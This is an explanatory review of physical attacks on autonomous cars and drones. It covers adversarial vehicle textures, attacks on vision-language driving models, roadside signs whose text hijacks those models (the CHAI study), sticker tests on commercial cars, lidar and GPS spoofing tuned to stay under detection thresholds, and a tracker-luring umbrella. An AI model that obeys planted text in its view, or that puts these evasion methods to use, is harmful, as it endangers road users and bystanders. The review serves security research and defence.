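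They also changed what the search rewards. A texture with a good average may still fail badly from a few directions, and a moving car's camera could pass through one of them. R-PGA therefore concentrates on the hardest conditions by minimising a smooth approximation of the maximum:

τ × log [ sum over conditions of exp(loss ÷ τ) ]

In this formula, a high loss means the detector still finds the vehicle, and τ controls how strongly the hardest cases dominate. With τ = 1 and losses of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the first condition receives about 95 percent of the weight, compared with 25 percent in an ordinary average.

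Lou and colleagues designed the texture to fool YOLOv3 and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 4,320 images covering six kinds of weather and light, four distances and all directions around the car. Average precision on YOLOv3 fell from 0.525 for the unpainted car to 0.023. The average across YOLOv3 and five detectors not used in the design fell from 0.613 to 0.068, while the best earlier texture reduced it to 0.133. A texture designed without the emphasis on hard conditions reduced it to 0.097, so better rendering probably accounts for a good part of the improvement over the earlier texture.

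The team then printed the texture on stickers for a 1:24 scale toy car and took about 1,200 photographs from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 0.913 to 0.284, a large drop, but much smaller than in the simulator. The paper reports that R-PGA beat the best competing texture by 6.1 points, but its own results include an older texture, ACTIVE, at 0.328, which reduces the lead to 4.4 points.

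The texture worked much less well against two larger general-purpose vision models. Average precision fell from 0.899 to 0.742 on DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 on GLIP. These drops support Lou and colleagues' claim that even advanced models are vulnerable, but both models still found most of the cars under a texture that had almost completely hidden them from YOLOv3. The comparison did not include a random texture, so some of the drop may come from painting a car in an unusual way.

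### Textures against vision-language driving models

A vision-language driving model converts an image into internal features, then uses them to answer in sentences, so an attacker cannot simply lower the score of a "car" box. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked the internal features instead. They searched for a vehicle texture that made these features as different as possible from those of the unpainted vehicle. The texture did not target any one answer, so it could disrupt replies to many different questions.

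They tested it in CARLA on Dolphins, a vision-language model built for driving. The attack succeeded on 78 percent of planning tasks, 56 percent of prediction tasks and 28 percent of perception tasks, an average of 54 percent. Textures from earlier research on ordinary detectors averaged at most 24 percent. A random texture never succeeded, but it changed the wording of the answers. A separate language model scored the replies 8.2 out of 10 with the random texture and 4.3 with the calculated one.

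These results are weak evidence of how a real car would behave. The simulated camera looked down on the vehicle at angles between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, and the attack weakened as the angle became shallower. A camera behind a windscreen views the car in front almost horizontally, so the test left out the view that matters most on the road. Kong and colleagues did not print the texture, and they acknowledge that the attack still works mainly when the attacker knows the model fully.

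### Signs that give instructions

Vision-language models can also read, so a simpler attack is to put an ordinary sentence on a sign beside the road or on a roof. If a model wrongly treats the sentence as an instruction, it may change its plan. Unlike a calculated pattern, the sign works without causing a recognition error.

In the 2025 study *CHAI*, short for command hijacking against embodied AI, Luis Burbano and colleagues used a language model to search for wording that would redirect a vehicle. They placed signs with this wording in the camera's view and tested them on vision-language systems for driving, emergency drone landing and tracking objects from the air, and on a small real robotic vehicle. The signs redirected these systems more often than earlier attacks did. The weakness is therefore not confined to one kind of vehicle, although cars and drones in use today do not typically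 let a language model choose their actions, as these research systems do.

Written instructions avoid some of the problems that weaken printed patterns. Letters are large, simple shapes designed to remain readable in poor light and from an angle. Many models have learned to read the same languages, so an attacker may not need access to a model's weights. The letters still have to be large enough for the camera. If a model needs letters about 10 pixels tall, the example camera can read 20-centimetre letters from 6.4 metres, and a drone 50 metres up would need letters about 1.6 metres tall. People can read the words too, so a suspicious sign is easier to notice than a patch that looks like abstract art.

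A car cannot safely ignore all text, because drivers have to obey temporary signs such as "road closed". The model has to judge who put up a sign and whether it applies, which is harder than reading it. A conventional detector with a fixed list of classes avoids the problem because it cannot turn an unexpected sentence into a command.

### Four commercial cars and 30 attacks

Almost all of these results come from research models, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested cars that people can buy in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four of these five 2023 and 2024 models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. An agreement with the manufacturers prevented them from revealing which four they used or which result belonged to which car, so they called the cars C1 to C4.

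The team had no access to the cars' software, so they chose three published attacks that had worked on unfamiliar research models: RP2, SIB and FTE. RP2 comes from the stop-sign research by Eykholt and colleagues. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that they performed about as well as the originals or better. They calculated each attack against two publicly available detectors, which produced six stickers for each type of sign.

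The tests took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, with the cars driving at 5 miles an hour towards a stop sign or a 25-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed every unaltered sign correctly. Since some cars recognise only one of the two signs, there were five combinations of car and sign and 30 attack tests in all, each repeated three times:

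| Car | Sign | Stickers that hid the sign | Detection kept after the sign disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful stickers worked against C2's recognition of stop signs in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7 percent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent against unfamiliar models. FTE had the best reported results, with a rate of 89.8 percent and a success against a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

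Three runs are too few to establish a rate of exactly 100 percent or zero. An attack that works 37 percent of the time would still succeed in all three runs one time in 20. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, and a brand's other models may use different software.

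### Why one good look can defeat a sticker

The last column of the table suggests a possible reason for the low success rate. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object in memory for no more than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign and its location in memory until they had passed it.

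This makes hiding a sign much harder. If the car detects the sign even once on its approach, the attack fails. Making a car detect a sign that is not there becomes easier, because one false detection is enough. Suppose the approach contains m separate opportunities for detection, and the attack succeeds at each with probability f:

hiding success = f^m

false-sign success = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 50 percent and five opportunities, hiding a sign succeeds about 3 percent of the time, while creating a false one succeeds about 97 percent of the time. A test that averages over single images would score both attacks at 50 percent.

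Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to reassess attacks on stop signs in which the attacker had full knowledge of the detector:

| Hiding attack | Average over single images | Estimate with stored detections |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the stop sign in nearly every image taken from beyond 20 metres but in only 10 percent of those taken from 5 to 10 metres, so an approaching car would almost certainly detect the sign in time. On six detectors that the attacks had not targeted, the average success rate for hiding signs fell from 39.1 to 12.6 percent, much closer to the rate on the commercial cars. SIB's method for creating a false stop sign reached an estimated 64.2 percent on the same detectors, but the team did not test false signs on the four cars.

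Stored detections probably explain part of the gap, but not all of the results. C1 did not store signs and still resisted every attack, while the only car that failed did store them. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the research models for the attacks to work. The formula also treats each detection opportunity as independent, although a sticker that fools a detector at 20 metres is probably more likely to fool it at 19. That would make hiding easier than estimated.

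The low test speed may also have helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, but less than 4 at 30. A faster car has fewer opportunities to detect the sign, so the same stickers might work more often on a real road. The study measured what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car would have driven through a junction.

### The dispute over practical importance

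Researchers who regard printed patterns as a serious threat can point to high success rates in simulation, effects that survive printing, and now a car on sale whose stop-sign recognition failed in every run with either of two stickers. The low average success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker does not have to pick a sticker at random. Someone with access to the same model as C2 could try all six, keep one that works and use it against other cars with the same software. The two stickers that worked matter much more to that attacker than the 28 failures.

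The main reason to doubt the threat is that attacks transfer poorly between systems. The same six stickers never hid the stop sign from C1, and none of the stickers made for speed limit signs worked on any car. R-PGA's texture lost most of its effect on larger models, and the aerial patches barely outperformed plain designs on detectors. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Hartnett and colleagues had earlier tested printed patches and also concluded that the threat to overhead detection may be lower than previous work suggested. An attacker without access to the target system would have little reason to expect success, and a software update could stop a working attack.

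Confirmed use outside research is rare. The striped lorries in Ukraine are the nearest comparison, but nobody has shown that their crews optimised the pattern against a detector. The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because there may be no record of why a car missed a stop sign, and investigators could mistake a calculated sticker for graffiti. A more convincing reason to expect few attacks is that easier methods exist. A vandal can cover a stop sign with a bag, which works on every make of car and on human drivers as well. A printed pattern is mainly useful when the attacker wants people to keep recognising the sign while a particular machine does not.

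## Spoofed cameras, lidar and satellite navigation

Spoofing usually needs equipment running nearby at the right moment, whereas a printed pattern stays in place for every vehicle that passes. But spoofing leaves nothing on the road afterwards, and it can affect sensors that a sticker would not. Light aimed at a camera or lidar can make it detect an object that isn't there or miss a real one, and a false radio signal can shift the position a vehicle calculates.

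### Projected pictures

A camera records the light that reaches it, whether that light comes from a person or from a projected picture of one. A single camera also cannot tell the two apart by apparent size alone. Under the pinhole relation, a person 1.7 metres tall standing 20 metres away appears 27 pixels tall in the example camera, and so does a picture 85 centimetres tall on a surface 10 metres away. Software that infers distance from the usual height of people would place the picture at 20 metres.

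In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues tested such "phantoms" on a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns human drivers. They had no access to either system's software. Between them, the two systems treated projected people and road signs as real. A stop sign that appeared for less than half a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen made the Tesla stop. The Model X also had a forward radar at the time, which could not have detected a flat picture as an obstacle, so the car evidently acted on the camera alone.

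Schneier (2019), in *Another Attack Against Driverless Cars*, describes a related experiment in which a drone followed a Renault Captur and projected fake road signs for 100 milliseconds at a time, too briefly for people to notice. Despite the title, the Captur had a human driver and its system only gave advice, so the experiment produced a false reading but did not make the car manoeuvre.

A picture shown for 100 milliseconds would appear in three images from a camera that takes 30 a second. A tracker that required ten detections in a row would ignore it, but at 50 km/h the car would travel 4.6 metres before the tracker confirmed a real pedestrian. A brief picture of a sign may be enough to fool a car, because some of the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it.

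Daylight is a bigger obstacle for the attacker, because a projector can only add light. On a street lit at 10 lux (a unit of illumination), an extra 50 lux makes the picture six times as bright as its surroundings. In full sun, at around 100,000 lux, the same light makes it only 0.05% brighter. A bright roadside screen avoids much of this problem, but the attacker has to gain control of it.

### Light that distorts stereo depth

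A stereo pair would measure the wall behind a projected person, and so expose the picture as flat. But strong light can corrupt the stereo calculation itself. Two lights shining at a stereo pair each leave a bright patch in both images. If the software matches the patch from one light with the patch from the other, the disparity is wrong and so is the distance. For the example pair, with its cameras 10 centimetres apart, a false disparity of 16 pixels gives

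0.1 × 320 ÷ 16 = 2 metres

however far away the lights really are.

*DoubleStar* (2022), by Ce Zhou and colleagues, used this effect with both light beams and the lens flare they cause. The attack produced false depth on two commercial stereo cameras. It also made a flying commercial drone stop suddenly or drift away from an obstacle that did not exist. The false depth reached 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day. The attacker needed a clear line of sight to the drone's cameras but no access to its software.

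### False laser echoes

A lidar measures distance by timing echoes, so a pulse of the right wavelength that arrives at the right moment creates a false point. The simplest method is to receive the lidar's pulse and send it back. The returned pulse cannot arrive sooner than light travels to the attacker's device and back, so the false object appears at least as far away as the device. To place an object closer, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire next and in which direction.

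Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured how well spoofing works on nine lidars. The lidar and spoofing device were stationary and at most 10 metres apart. Almost all earlier research had used one older model, the Velodyne VLP-16, whose firing pattern is predictable. On that model, the team injected more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees, compared with about 200 points in most earlier injection attacks.

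Earlier teams estimated that a convincing fake car close ahead takes about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. They could not produce that many, so they searched for smaller patterns that exploited a weakness in the detector. With 6,000 points, an attacker can draw the whole car without knowing of such a weakness. Individual points are typically off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifts by about 35 centimetres between scans.

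### What newer lidars prevent

Many newer lidars vary the moment at which they fire, originally so that several of them can work side by side without interference. An attacker who cannot predict the firing time cannot control the distance:

error in distance = speed of light × error in timing ÷ 2

An uncertainty of 100 nanoseconds scatters the false points by 15 metres. Sato and colleagues measured five lidars with this feature and found that the typical scatter ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres, so the protection varies widely between models.

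Another defence is pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar marks its own pulses and ignores echoes without the mark. The Hesai XT32 appears to do this by sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap. Random pulses sometimes match the gap. A more complicated mark would need more pulses and therefore more laser power, but eye safety limits how much power the lidar can use.

| Lidar | Feature that hinders injection | False points injected |
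|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers fire at once | 9,711 |
| Livox Horizon | Varied timing | 19,182 |
| Helios | Varied timing | 3,203 |
| RealSense L515 | Varied timing | 321 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 |
| OS1-32 | Varied timing | 28 |

The number of points poorly indicates how dangerous a false object is. The team could draw a shape of its choice only on the VLP-16. On the VLP-32c, false points came in pairs at the same distance, and the Horizon's 19,182 points were noise that hid the outline of the laboratory.

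An attacker can use that noise to hide objects. Flooding the sensor with pulses replaces real returns with false ones at random distances, and the attacker doesn't need to know when the lidar fires. In the stationary tests, this removed more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. Most researchers call the method spoofing, but it is closer to jamming, the term used in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). According to that paper, the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. A car might well detect that part of its point cloud had turned to noise, but it still couldn't locate a pedestrian hidden there.

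### A moving car on a test road

A stationary lidar 10 metres away is easy to attack. Earlier physical attacks reached at most 15 metres and worked on moving lidars only at about 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a car with a lidar on its roof, driven at 10 to 60 km/h along a private road where a pedestrian stood beside the lane. A roadside device tracked the lidar automatically and attacked it from up to 110 metres away. The set-up assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

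The team tested a Livox Horizon, which has varied timing, and a Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting. The attack on the Horizon needed no knowledge of its scanning. The attack on the AT128 was a new version that required partial knowledge of the scan timing. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, taking a successful attack to mean a miss, next to how often it missed the pedestrian with no attack at all:

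| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

In the Horizon tests, the detector found the pedestrian in every scan between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack. Under attack, it missed him in at least 85 percent of scans over the same range. At most distances, the attack worked at least as well with the car moving at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h.

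The AT128 results are convincing only at longer range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the reported 50 percent success rate equals the detector's ordinary failure rate, so the attack had no measurable effect there. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to scans in which their device failed to receive the lidar's light. The two lidars also ran different detectors, so the table does not show how much protection fingerprinting alone gives.

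Sato and colleagues stress the 20-metre mark because it is the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting any delay. With a half-second delay, a car that first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres would hit him at about 39 km/h. However, even with a high miss rate in single scans, the car may detect him before that point. The car covers the stretch from 30 to 20 metres in 0.6 seconds, or six scans at a common rate of ten a second. If the scans were independent, a 96 percent miss rate would leave a 78 percent chance of missing the pedestrian in all six.

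For injection, the team used an older lidar, the VLP-32c, whose full pattern the attacker has to know. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the device injected an average of about 1,000 points of a false wall at 20 to 30 metres, but only about 250 at 50 to 60 metres.

The same team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that used Autoware, an open-source driving system, and a VLP-32c lidar. At 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there throughout the attack. At 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable car, though without the attack it had stopped 7 metres short. These runs show that the attack can change how a vehicle moves, but they were slow, and the vehicle used only lidar to detect objects.

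The last condition matters for robotaxis. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces lidar attacks to their consequences and finds that hiding an object leads to a collision only if lidar dominates the sensor fusion. A Waymo car's cameras and radar would still detect the pedestrian. Sato and colleagues did not test any company's robotaxi and acknowledge that such vehicles may have their own countermeasures.

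### How a false satellite signal works

A satellite navigation receiver needs signals from at least four satellites. An error of 10 nanoseconds in one signal's travel time changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 3 metres. Civilian signal formats are public, and most civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them, although Galileo now offers authentication to receivers that support it.

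Satellite navigation signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are very weak when they reach the receiver. Xu and colleagues explain that stronger false signals can draw the receiver away from the real ones. The sender can then make the receiver calculate the wrong location by changing the false signals' apparent travel times or the satellite positions they contain.

A false position can have indirect effects. A drone may land because it calculates that it has entered a no-fly zone. A car that uses its position to predict where the next traffic light will appear in the camera image may obey the wrong light, even though its camera works perfectly.

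Small drones are especially exposed to GPS spoofing. Most rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted areas and return home, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026).

### A drift too slow for a jump test

The obvious check for spoofing is to look for sudden jumps. Suppose a hovering drone raises an alarm whenever its reported position changes by more than 1 metre in a second. A false signal that moves the position by 0.2 metres every second uses only a fifth of that allowance. After a minute, the error is

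0.2 × 60 = 12 metres

and the alarm has stayed silent throughout. If the drone tries to hold its position, it flies 12 metres the other way to cancel the apparent movement.

A Kalman filter with a limit on acceptable measurements can fail in much the same way. Imagine that the filter moves its estimate halfway towards each new reading, once a second. The estimate follows the drift, and the gap between prediction and reading settles at

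0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 metres

A limit of 1 metre would never reject the false readings, because the filter has already accepted most of the error that came before.

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, observed this in simulation with ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. The autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm at any drift rate they tested, from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. A separate monitor that examined the whole sequence of small discrepancies detected all 20 attacks at each rate, though it also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. A slow drift is therefore much easier to detect with a test that takes earlier readings into account than with one that considers each reading separately.

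### Interference outside the laboratory

Aviation has the most systematic records. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the airline association IATA reported in June 2025 that losses of GPS signal on aircraft had risen by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. The increase shows that interference has become much more common, but the figure comes from airliners and does not measure how many drones were affected. It also counts lost signals, which point to jamming more often than spoofing.

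In the best-documented capture of a drone, a team led by the Texas engineer Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2012. The team had official permission and transmitted from more than half a kilometre away. It had to know roughly where the drone was so that the false signals would line up with the real ones. The false position indicated that the drone was rising, so it descended, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground.

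Jamming can do as much damage as spoofing and requires less precision. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, cite a display in Hong Kong in which 46 drones crashed after somebody jammed their GPS.

### Vision as the fallback

A drone that cannot trust satellite signals can navigate using a camera and inertial sensors. This method, called visual-inertial odometry, needs no map or outside signal, but its position estimate drifts. Xu and colleagues also note that researchers have spoofed inertial sensors, so that part of the method can be attacked.

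Stored aerial images give the drone a fixed reference for correcting the drift. Its software compares the view below with these images and looks for the position where the two fit best. From a height of 100 metres, the example camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, and each pixel spans 31 centimetres of ground. A good match could in principle fix the position to within about a pixel, but the software also needs an accurate measurement of the drone's tilt, because an error of 1 degree shifts the view by about 1.7 metres at that height.

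The two methods work well together because odometry updates the position estimate between matches. Neither depends on radio, so a transmitter that defeats satellite navigation doesn't affect them.

### Snow, water and moving ground

Both methods need visible detail. Fresh snow or calm water can look nearly the same from one image to the next, so the software finds too few points to follow. A view of crop rows or identical roofs may match the stored images equally well in several places. The stored images also go out of date when snow covers landmarks, farmers harvest fields or, in a war zone, shelling destroys buildings.

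Moving texture is more dangerous than missing texture because it produces a confident wrong answer. A downward camera calculates speed from how fast the ground shifts in the image:

speed = height × pixels per second ÷ focal length in pixels

Suppose the drone hovers 20 metres above a river that flows at 0.5 metres a second. The surface moves across the camera's image at 8 pixels a second, just as solid ground would if the drone were flying upstream at 0.5 metres a second. If the drone corrects for this apparent movement, it drifts 30 metres downstream in a minute. Accelerometers help little, because a steady drift involves no change in speed.

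Drew Davidson and colleagues created this effect on purpose in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016). They could steer hovering drones sideways by altering the texture beneath them, because the drones used a downward camera to hold steady. The attackers had to alter the ground in view but needed no access to the software. Height severely limits the attack because the area in view grows with the square of the height. A drone's camera covers 625 times as much ground at 50 metres as at 2 metres, and a projected pattern would fill only a tiny part of that area.

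Even when nobody interferes with the camera, a fallback that drifts limits how slow a satellite spoofing attack it can expose. Suppose its error can grow at up to γ metres a second over a flight of T seconds. To avoid false alarms, the drone has to tolerate a disagreement of γT between the two positions. An attack that starts at time t and moves the satellite position at v metres a second produces a disagreement of v(T − t). In the worst case, the fallback happens to drift the same way and hides γT of that. The attack becomes detectable only when

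v(T − t) − γT > γT, or v > 2γT ÷ (T − t)

If vision drifts by up to 3 centimetres a second and the attack starts 15 seconds into a one-minute flight, the limit is 8 centimetres a second. An attacker who stays just below it can shift the drone by up to 3.6 metres. Park and Yoo derived this limit and checked it in simulations where the attack also started a quarter of the way through the flight. The limit rose by 2.66 centimetres a second for every centimetre a second of drift, against a predicted 2.67, and measurement noise added another 1.3 centimetres a second. In simulated flights with rendered camera images, their visual reference was accurate to about 6 centimetres within a range of roughly 4 metres and then diverged.

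### Attacks on lidar positioning

Cars can also find their position without satellites by scan matching, in which software shifts and rotates each new lidar scan until it fits a stored map or earlier scans as closely as possible. How well this works depends on which way the surfaces face. Suppose a scan contains 90 points on the walls beside a straight street and 10 on a building at its end. The 90 points fix the car's position across the street but not along it, because sliding the scan forwards doesn't change its distance from the side walls. Only the 10 points on the end building fix the car's position along the street.

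In the usual calculation, each point adds its constraint to a matrix in the direction that its surface faces. For this street, the totals are

along the street: 10

across the street: 90

Hiding the building at the end of the street removes only a tenth of the points but reduces the first total to zero. The scan then can't be used to determine how far along the street the car has travelled.

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to choose where to attack. They scored each point by how closely its constraint lined up with the weakest direction of the whole scan. The danger is greatest where many high-scoring points lie close together, because one device can affect only about 80 degrees of the scan in their model. Open areas with a few buildings on one side are therefore more vulnerable than streets with buildings all round.

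In simulation, the size of the error depended mostly on where the team placed the device. Removing points caused an average error of 1.1 metres across 200 random positions, but 14.1 metres at the position their method chose. Injecting points caused an average error of 0.7 metres at the random positions and 11.0 metres at the chosen one.

They then attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 metres away. The attacker knew the vehicle's fixed route and the model of its lidar but not its positioning software. The team tried three common programs:

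| Positioning software | Error with points removed | Error with false points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper claims errors of at least 4.2 metres with all three programs, but this holds only when the attack removes points. The smallest error in the table is still several times the 0.74 metres that would take a car over the lane line on a motorway. Adding points did more damage than removing them in most of the simulations, but outdoors the device could add points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

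Two test conditions made the attack easier. The vehicle determined its position from lidar alone, without inertial sensors or satellite navigation, and the team cut the lidar's range to 50 metres so that some parts of the route would offer few features. The figures measure errors in the estimated position, not how far a car would have strayed from its lane.

Later work tries to relax some of these conditions. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes an attack that hides the parts of the surroundings that matter most for matching, without firing anything at the sensor. Its evaluation used standard driving datasets and point clouds recorded by real vehicles. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack that uses changing false points and is meant to work in any surroundings.

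### Drone swarms

Drones that fly together can check one another. If each drone reports its satellite position and also measures its distance from its neighbours by radio, a drone with a false position stands out because the two no longer agree. The check fails if the same error affects every drone. Add a shift c to the positions of drones i and j, and the difference between them is

(position of i + c) − (position of j + c) = position of i − position of j

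Comparisons within a swarm can't reveal a shift common to all its drones, because the shift cancels out. Park and Yoo simulated a published detector that relies on such comparisons against a slow, common drift. The detector raised an alarm in 1.7 percent of cases, below the 5 percent false-alarm rate its designers would expect.

It is uncertain whether anyone could carry out this attack on a large swarm. Park and Yoo cite a proof that a single transmitter can shift up to nine receivers by exactly the same amount. With more receivers, a single transmitter would distort the formation, which the drones could detect. To avoid this, the attacker would have to coordinate several transmitters over a wide area. The study assumes the attacker knows the defence, and it used no real drones or radio equipment.

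Yao and colleagues studied attacks in which spoofing one drone makes a different one crash. Each drone in a typical swarm combines commands to fly towards the destination, avoid obstacles and other drones, and stay with the group. Suppose a drone needs to move right at 1 metre a second to avoid an obstacle. If a spoofed neighbour reports a false position too far to the left, the command to stay with the group may be to move left at the same speed. The two commands cancel, and the drone flies straight at the obstacle.

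In simulations, the attack worked with GPS shifts of 5 or 10 metres. Many defences for single drones ignore errors of that size because ordinary GPS readings can be off by as much. The spoofed drone does not crash, so investigators may not suspect it. The attacker must know the swarm's route, the obstacle's location and the control algorithm, and confine the false signal to one drone.

The paper describes two programs that search for vulnerable combinations of drones and timing. The first found one in 48.8 percent of searches on one control algorithm and in none on another. The second found one in 60.2 percent of searches on the first algorithm and 86.5 percent on the second. These percentages measure how often the programs found a flaw, not how often a spoofed swarm would crash. A search that finds no flaws can be misleading, since the second algorithm had flaws that the first program missed.

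## How a wrong reading becomes a wrong movement

A false position or a missed stop sign causes harm only when it affects how the vehicle moves. The software between the sensors and the motors smooths readings, tracks objects, keeps safety margins and corrects the vehicle's course many times a second. These steps often remove a large error that appears in only one image, but a smaller error that repeats in every image can pass through them and cause a collision.

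### Smoothing and tracking

Suppose a smoothing filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading, and the car ahead is 20 metres away. One wrong reading of 30 metres raises the estimate to 22 metres, and five correct readings bring it back to 20.7. If every reading is just 2 metres too high, the estimate climbs to almost 22 metres and stays there. Heavier smoothing would reduce the effect of the single error further but delay the response when the car ahead brakes.

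Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the two thresholds that a typical tracker adds. At 30 images a second, the settings they cite start a track after 6 images in a row with a detection and delete it after 60 without one. To erase a car from the tracker's list, an attack has to hide it for two full seconds. If the attack works on each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

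chance of hiding the car in 60 images in a row = p⁶⁰

An attack that fools 90 percent of images would do this about once in 550 attempts. Even one that fools 98 percent would do it only 30 percent of the time.

However, the same memory makes a tracker vulnerable to small shifts. Jia and colleagues altered driving videos so that the detector lost the real box and reported a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker's Kalman filter then calculated a speed from the shift. A shift of 10 centimetres between images a thirtieth of a second apart gives a speed of 3 metres a second. If a parked car's track kept that speed for two seconds, it would move 6 metres, enough to carry it into the road. The real car may then be too far from its predicted position to match the old track, and the tracker needs six detections to start a new one.

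On 20 video clips, fooling the detector for three frames in a row redirected nearly every track, compared with at most 25 percent for attacks that only erased the detection box. Because the videos were recorded, the test doesn't show whether a car would have braked.

### Margins and feedback

Planning margins absorb small errors, however long they last. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. A steady half-metre error in its estimated position leaves it in the lane, but a 1-metre error takes it over the line.

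Feedback corrects errors in movement but not errors in measurement. If wind pushes a drone half a metre off course, the next images show the displacement and the controller flies it back. If the measured position is off by half a metre, the controller moves the drone until that measurement matches the target, which leaves the drone half a metre from where it should be.

Drones that follow a person are especially exposed to this problem, because many of them judge distance from the size of the person's box in the image. The controller flies forwards when the box is smaller than it was at the start and backwards when it is larger. Under the pinhole relation, a person of height s at the starting distance d₀ has a box of height

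f × s ÷ d₀

where f is the focal length in pixels. If the tracker reports only a fraction r of the true height, the box it reports at distance d is

r × f × s ÷ d

The drone stops when the two are equal. The focal length and the person's height cancel, which leaves

d = r × d₀

In the example camera, a person 1.7 metres tall is 54 pixels tall at 10 metres. If the tracker reports 30 percent of the true height, the drone flies forwards until it is 3 metres away, where the person is really 181 pixels tall and the reported height is 54 pixels again. This assumes that the 30 percent refers to the box's height or width. If it refers to the area, each side is √0.3 ≈ 55 percent of its true length and the drone stops at 5.5 metres.

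One misread image barely matters here. Even at 5 metres a second, the drone covers only 17 centimetres before the next image, and if the box in that image is correct, the drone moves back. Flying from 10 metres to 3 at that speed takes 1.4 seconds, so the drone would have to misread 42 images in a row.

A constant error does not by itself cause a collision. If the reported fraction r stays the same, the drone stops at r × d₀, where d₀ is the distance it would keep without the error. It approaches only while r is smaller than d ÷ d₀, where d is its current distance. To pull the drone all the way in, r has to keep falling as the distance does, for example from 30 percent at 10 metres to 10 percent at 3 metres.

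### The FlyTrap umbrella

Xie, Fakih and colleagues used this geometry in *FlyTrap*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They printed calculated patterns on umbrellas, which a person opens and points at the drone following them. The drone's tracker compares each new image with a picture of the person from the start of the flight. The pattern makes the tracker output a small box inside the umbrella, with enough confidence for the controller to act on it.

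Earlier attacks made trackers lose their target, but an operator can select the target again. A drone that flies close comes within range of a net gun, light-based attacks such as DoubleStar, or the umbrella itself. The person holding the umbrella might be a criminal evading the police or someone trying to stop a stalker.

Because the box covers part of the umbrella, the stopping distance also depends on the umbrella's size. If the umbrella is 1.2 metres across and the box covers 30 percent of its height, the drone is following a patch 36 centimetres tall instead of a person 1.7 metres tall. It therefore stops at 21 percent of its starting distance, or 2.1 metres if it started at 10 metres. The paper's derivation is less rigorous because it defines the shrinkage as a ratio of areas and then uses it as a ratio of lengths.

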